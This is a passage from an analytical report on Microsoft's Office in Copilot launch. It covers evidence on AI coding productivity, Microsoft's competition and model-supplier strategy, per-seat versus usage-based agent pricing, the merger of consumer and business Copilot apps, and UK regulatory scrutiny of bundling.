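Software development has better evidence on whether faster work leads to more finished work, because researchers can count both the changes programmers make and the programs they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who started using AI tools with similar developers. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work with a developer, and agents that work alone.

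Developers recorded more changes to their code with each generation of AI coding tools. The cumulative increase was 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the 180% increase in changes came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a larger gap for the latest tools, which produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

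Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, output would grow only if both increased in fixed proportion, while above 1, more of one could readily make up for less of the other. At 0.25, a lot more AI work achieves little unless people can also do more of their part.

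The same thing can happen with the account manager's brief for Halden. Suppose she takes two hours to draft it and three more to check the facts and get the discount approved. If Copilot cuts the drafting to half an hour, that step is four times as fast, but the whole job still takes 3.5 hours instead of five. She could finish at most 43% more briefs in the same time. If the finance director has time to approve only four a week, the account manager may not finish any more than she does now.

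This comparison works best for documents that several people have to check, such as contracts and annual reports. It works less well for a memo to one colleague, where writing the draft is most of the job and a faster draft means a faster memo. The software study is also weakened by the fact that developers chose when to start using AI. Some may have started just as they were about to write more code anyway, so the increase in changes may be partly a coincidence.

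In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in overall app use. This result may be more important for offices, because documents need readers too. If Copilot helps a department write twice as many reports, its managers don't get twice as much time to read them, and the company may be worse off than with fewer, shorter ones.

Faster work can also mean more corrections later. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers who use AI more are more likely to have to undo released changes. The office equivalent is a budget that the board sends back because the total is wrong. A company that measures only how quickly its employees produce budgets would still count this one as a gain.

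### Office in Copilot

Office in Copilot is too new for studies like these. A six-month experiment that began at its general release would end in May 2027. The growth rates Microsoft reported in October don't cover it either, because the quarter ended on September 30, before Microsoft introduced the feature.

Most of the earlier studies compared people who had Copilot with people who didn't. A company that already pays for Copilot instead needs to know whether editing a document in the Copilot app is any better than using the assistant inside Word and Excel, as its employees already can.

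A company can test this itself. It could take 60 employees who write similar reports, choose 30 at random to work in the Copilot app for two months, and have the others use Copilot inside the Office programs. The most useful measures would be the time from the request to the approved report and the number of corrections after approval. Counting drafts or conversations would mostly measure how much people used Copilot.

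## What the launch shows about Microsoft's strategy

Microsoft had business reasons to put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot whether or not employees work faster there. People can now ask Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini for a report or a budget, so Microsoft can't count on that work starting in Word or Excel. The new app also gives Microsoft more say over which AI models do the work, and more ways to charge for it.

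### Competition for the first request

Herrera reported in September that Nadella wants the new Copilot to win subscriptions and to keep AI rivals from sidelining Microsoft's lucrative office software. Annie Pearl, a Copilot executive, told him that Microsoft wants the app to become "an all-in-one productivity suite". Mary Jo Foley, an analyst who has covered Microsoft for decades, wrote in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (2026) that the app, like similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant to keep customers within a single environment.

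These rivals handle office files differently. In September 2025, Anthropic enabled Claude to create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files within a conversation, and a month later it began testing a version that works inside Excel. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could produce spreadsheets and presentations from July 2025. Google has its own editors, Docs, Sheets and Slides, which can also open Office files. It began including its Gemini assistant in its business plans in January 2025.

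| Product | How people get a document from the assistant | Where they usually edit it by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office in Copilot | A request in the Copilot app | The same app, with Microsoft's editors |
| Claude | A conversation, or a request inside Excel | Word, Excel or PowerPoint |
| ChatGPT | A conversation or a task for its agent | Office or a similar program, after downloading the file |
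| Gemini | A request in Docs, Sheets or Slides | The same program, with Google's editors |

The rivals' rows cover features available by early 2026, and current versions can probably do more. Microsoft's clearest advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI is that it owns the editors and, in most offices, the system that stores the files and controls access to them. Its advantage over Google, which has its own versions of all of these, is smaller and comes mainly from users' habits and the many complicated Excel workbooks that companies don't want to rebuild.

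Suppose the account manager asks Claude for the Halden brief and receives a Word document. Her company still pays for Word, so Microsoft loses nothing that month. But Anthropic earns the fee for the AI work, and she will probably return to Claude to revise the brief. If employees come to use Word mostly to check finished documents, the finance director may ask at the next renewal whether everyone needs it, since cheaper programs open Word files too. If the account manager starts in Copilot instead, Microsoft chooses the model through Auto and can charge for longer tasks through Cowork.

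Companies show little sign so far of giving up Office. Microsoft's commercial seats were still growing by about 5% a year in October. But companies often sign multi-year contracts, so a shift in where people work would take time to show up in that figure. Microsoft is probably acting before it loses customers. That would be sensible, because employees used to starting in ChatGPT would be hard to win back.

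The defense works only if people like using Copilot. In February, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* that confusing branding and products that worked poorly together had frustrated users. A single app should help with the branding, but it will fix the other problem only if its parts work well together, and several are still in preview.

Microsoft could also neglect the products it is defending. In June, Okemwa (2026) argued in *Microsoft is burning its Windows and Office safety blanket* that the company was pursuing AI at the expense of Windows and Office. Office in Copilot partly answers this criticism by making the Office editors central to the AI product. But recent additions such as the accounting skills in Excel don't help people who use Excel without AI.

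### Rivals' models and Microsoft's own

Microsoft competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while running Copilot mostly on their models. Using both suppliers lets Microsoft offer whichever model is best and gives it some bargaining power with each. It also gives customers an alternative when one model does badly. Nadella said on the July earnings call, "You can't depend on any one model" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*).

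Microsoft is also building its own MAI models. In March 2026, it moved Mustafa Suleyman, who had run consumer Copilot, to that work full-time. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* quotes his plan to deliver "world class models for Microsoft over the next five years". In August, his lab presented MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft said the model matches leading ones on some software engineering benchmarks, Herrera reported. Microsoft launched more models at Ignite, led by MAI Code 2, Constantin reported.

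Microsoft can save money by using a model that isn't the best. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose an employee's Chat requests cost Microsoft $6 a month with a supplier's model, and one of Microsoft's own models could handle two-thirds of them equally well at half the price. The monthly cost would fall to $4, saving $720 million a year across 30 million seats. Savings like these would give Microsoft a reason to want a cheaper model for routine requests. Auto would make the change easy because it lets Copilot choose the model for the user.

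Microsoft still depends on its rivals for harder work. Cowork launched on Anthropic's models, and the models Microsoft added just before Ignite came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Results on software benchmarks don't show how well an MAI model would revise a contract or reconcile a budget. If OpenAI or Anthropic put a new model in its own app several months before giving it to Microsoft, Copilot users would notice. Having two suppliers helps when one has a problem, but it helps less if both favor their own apps.

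Microsoft also has money at stake in its rivals' success. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it held about 27% of OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models until 2032, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Later deals may have changed these terms, but in August Herrera still said that a large part of Azure's AI business came from OpenAI.

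When an office worker chooses ChatGPT over Copilot, Microsoft may lose a subscription but still earn something from renting computing capacity to OpenAI. Copilot and the rental business also compete for chips. Herrera reported that Microsoft was diverting computing resources toward improving Copilot, and it can't rent that capacity to OpenAI. Nadella's strategy is best described as avoiding dependence on any single model, but Microsoft still depends heavily on its suppliers as a group.

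### Why agents don't fit a fixed price

A fixed price per user works for Word because each additional memo costs Microsoft almost nothing, but an agent that runs for three hours uses expensive computing the whole time. Spataro told customers in September that long-running jobs "vary too much for a flat fee to absorb".

In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, each employee pays $30 a month. Ninety of them mostly ask short questions and cost Microsoft $5 each to serve, while ten run agents all day and cost $200 each.

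| | 10 heavy users | 20 heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue at $30 each | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of light users | 90 × $5 = $450 | 80 × $5 = $400 |
| Cost of heavy users | 10 × $200 = $2,000 | 20 × $200 = $4,000 |
| Result | $550 profit | $1,400 loss |

If ten employees learned to use agents, a profitable customer would become unprofitable. Microsoft could raise the price for everyone to $50, but the customer would then have a good reason to cancel licenses for its light users. That would leave Microsoft mostly with the users who are expensive to serve, and it would have to raise the price again.

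A fixed price with a usage limit would avoid the loss, and AI companies often sell individual subscriptions this way. But a limit stops the heaviest users partway through the month, and those may be the people who get the most from agents. Charging by use lets them continue if their employer thinks the work is worth it.

Microsoft decided to combine per-seat licenses with usage-based billing. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, calls this a "license-plus-consumption strategy". The French trade publication LeMagIT describes the same split in *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026), with the new functions billed by usage on top of a per-seat base.

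Spataro calls spending on agents "capital", which he says belongs to the business "the way headcount does". The claim is ambitious because companies spend far more on staff than on office software. If they came to pay for agents from their staff budgets, Microsoft could earn much more from each customer than it does from Word and Excel. But while a company can see what an employee gets done, there is still little good evidence on how much finished work agents add in offices. A finance director should treat credits as an ordinary software cost until the company has its own results.

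Microsoft is also limiting what people get without paying more. In April, it removed the free Copilot pane from Word, Excel and PowerPoint for unlicensed users at large organizations but left them Copilot in Outlook, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. During the August merger, Microsoft warned that some consumers would reach the limits on free chat sooner. They can buy a Microsoft 365 plan to get higher limits.

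Microsoft doesn't appear to report Copilot's revenue separately, so outsiders can only estimate it. Thirty million seats at the $30 monthly list price would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, since small businesses pay less and large ones often negotiate discounts. Copilot licenses are a substantial business, but a much smaller one than Azure, which brings in more than $100 billion a year.

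The October results gave outsiders even less information because they included no new seat total. The number of customers using credits rose more than 75%, but that figure counts a customer that spent $10 the same as one that spent $100,000. It therefore doesn't show whether credits bring in much money yet, or whether Microsoft makes a profit on them after paying for the models.

Charging by use could work against Microsoft's effort to get more people to use Copilot. In *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, Bishop (2026) presents the new app as a push to boost adoption and notes that Microsoft is moving more of its AI pricing to usage-based billing. People usually have to experiment before they find good uses for an agent, and they may experiment less when every failed attempt costs their department a few dollars. Microsoft has twice postponed default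 billing for small businesses because of its partners' concerns. It could reduce the problem by including some credits in each license, so employees could learn without running up a bill.

### The merger of the consumer and business apps

Microsoft had a different plan for consumers a year earlier. In October 2025, it gave Copilot an animated character called Mico, which listened and reacted in voice conversations. Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* (2025) quotes Microsoft's description of a character that "adapts to your vibe". Suleyman thought people might choose a warm assistant over others that were equally capable. This was a reasonable bet when the main assistants gave similar answers, as The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) says.

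Microsoft's consumer Copilot app didn't attract enough people. Nadella said in January that its daily users had nearly tripled in a year, but the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 38.5 million monthly users in July, less than 4% of ChatGPT's roughly one billion. These figures appear in GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026). Jacob Andreou, who had taken over Copilot in March, wrote to his staff in July that the product had to "earn and respect the right to exist in our customers' lives" and drop features that weren't catching on.

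Microsoft began merging the two apps on August 13, starting with a small group of Windows testers. The phone and web versions followed in mid-August, and the Windows and Mac versions were due in mid-September. Users can sign in with a personal account, a work account or both. Microsoft says data doesn't pass between the two accounts and employers can't see personal activity.

Business users mostly got a new name and icon. Consumers lost several features from August 18.

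| Feature | What it offered | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group Chat | A Copilot conversation shared by several people | Retired |
| Podcasts | AI-made audio discussions of websites and documents | Retired |
| Deep Research | Long reports based on web searches | Retired; Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers can use Researcher |
| Copilot Labs | Experimental features | Retired |
| Mico | An animated character for voice conversations | Moved to Copilot's education features as a tutor |

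Microsoft now says Group Chat users keep their own messages, in what looks like a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, but can't see what others wrote. Early reports had said they would lose their conversations completely. Subscribers to the cheaper Personal and Family plans can still open their old Deep Research reports and save them to Word, according to Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*.

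Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says Group Chat is ending as part of a focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions". Three months later, Nadella presented Workspaces, in which several people share one Copilot, as a highlight of Ignite. Microsoft evidently still likes the idea of a shared Copilot but now thinks it is more likely to succeed with teams at work than with friends planning a trip.

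Several commentators read the new app as a retreat. Herrera wrote that Microsoft had "returned to basics" by aiming its most capable technology at business customers. In *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים*, on the Israeli news site ynet, קאהאן (2026) described the personal Copilot as on its way to disappearing into the work product. *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, on the French site Developpez, went furthest and said Microsoft was leaving the personal chatbot race to focus exclusively on companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft revamps Copilot with code generation, agentic AI tools* (2026), a Reuters story, described the aim more neutrally as a "one-stop shop for office workers".

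Microsoft isn't focusing exclusively on business customers. It still has a free version of Copilot, sells consumer plans, and promised individual subscribers early access to Office in Copilot. It also said Copilot Health, which some consumers temporarily lost in the merger, would return. Merging apps isn't always a retreat, either. The Next Web points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had also folded separate tools into their main assistants, and both companies were growing. But Microsoft has stopped trying to win people over with Copilot's personality. It now offers individuals and companies much the same product, an assistant that helps with documents and tasks.

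This also hurts the business side. GeekWire notes that many people use the same AI assistant at home and at work. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years to plan holidays and write letters may well ask for it at the office. Microsoft can rely on IT departments to choose Copilot, but employees who prefer another assistant may leave their licenses unused.

The Next Web suggests judging the merger by whether monthly users rise sharply from 38.5 million. That is a fair test, but the single app makes it harder to apply because the new total could include people who open Copilot only for work. Microsoft could publish a better measure, the number of people who use Copilot with a personal account.

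### Concerns about bundling

Regulators tend to scrutinize companies that use a dominant product to promote a newer one. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software on May 14, 2026, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The investigation covers Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and Copilot. The CMA asked companies whether bundling, default settings or products that don't work well together had limited their choices.

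Customers told the CMA that it was hard to leave Microsoft. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes responses involving organizations as small as a parish council and a public-sector bill of £60 million. These complaints deserve some caution because unhappy customers are more likely to respond than contented ones, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to large companies.

On October 16, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power in an important digital activity. Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, reported that more than one million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reported that the regulator cited barriers to switching and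 was looking at how bundling affects Copilot's rivals.

The consultation has closed, and the page for the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) lists an outcome dated December 2. When the case opened, The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* gave February 2027 as the date for a decision on designation. Designation allows the CMA to set rules for Microsoft's conduct, on which it must consult separately, but doesn't itself require the company to change Copilot.

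The CMA is also investigating whether Microsoft misled consumers when it added Copilot to their Microsoft 365 plans and raised prices in January 2025 (Corbeels, 2026, *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*). As with the Australian case, Microsoft could still sell Office and Copilot together even if it lost.

Most companies pay for Copilot separately, so they can buy Microsoft 365 without the full assistant and use Claude or ChatGPT instead. Some prefer to get everything from Microsoft because their IT staff then have one set of permissions to manage. For businesses, then, the simplest complaint about bundling, that customers have to pay for Copilot to get Office, is fairly weak. It is stronger for plans such as Microsoft 365 E7, where a company that wants the other features pays for Copilot too.

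Office in Copilot raises a different concern about access. Microsoft can put its Word editor beside its own assistant. Anthropic can make a Word file or an Excel add-in, but it can't offer the same editor inside Claude without Microsoft's permission. Microsoft already lets online storage companies such as Box and Dropbox build the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint into their services. A regulator could ask it to offer AI companies similar terms, and customers could then choose an assistant without giving up the editor they know.

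The European Commission's case over Teams is a precedent for separating products. The rival chat service Slack complained in 2020, and in September 2025 Microsoft committed to selling Office without Teams at a lower price and to making Teams work better with competing products. By then, many companies had settled on Teams. If regulators take as long over Copilot, most offices will have chosen their AI assistant before any new rules apply.
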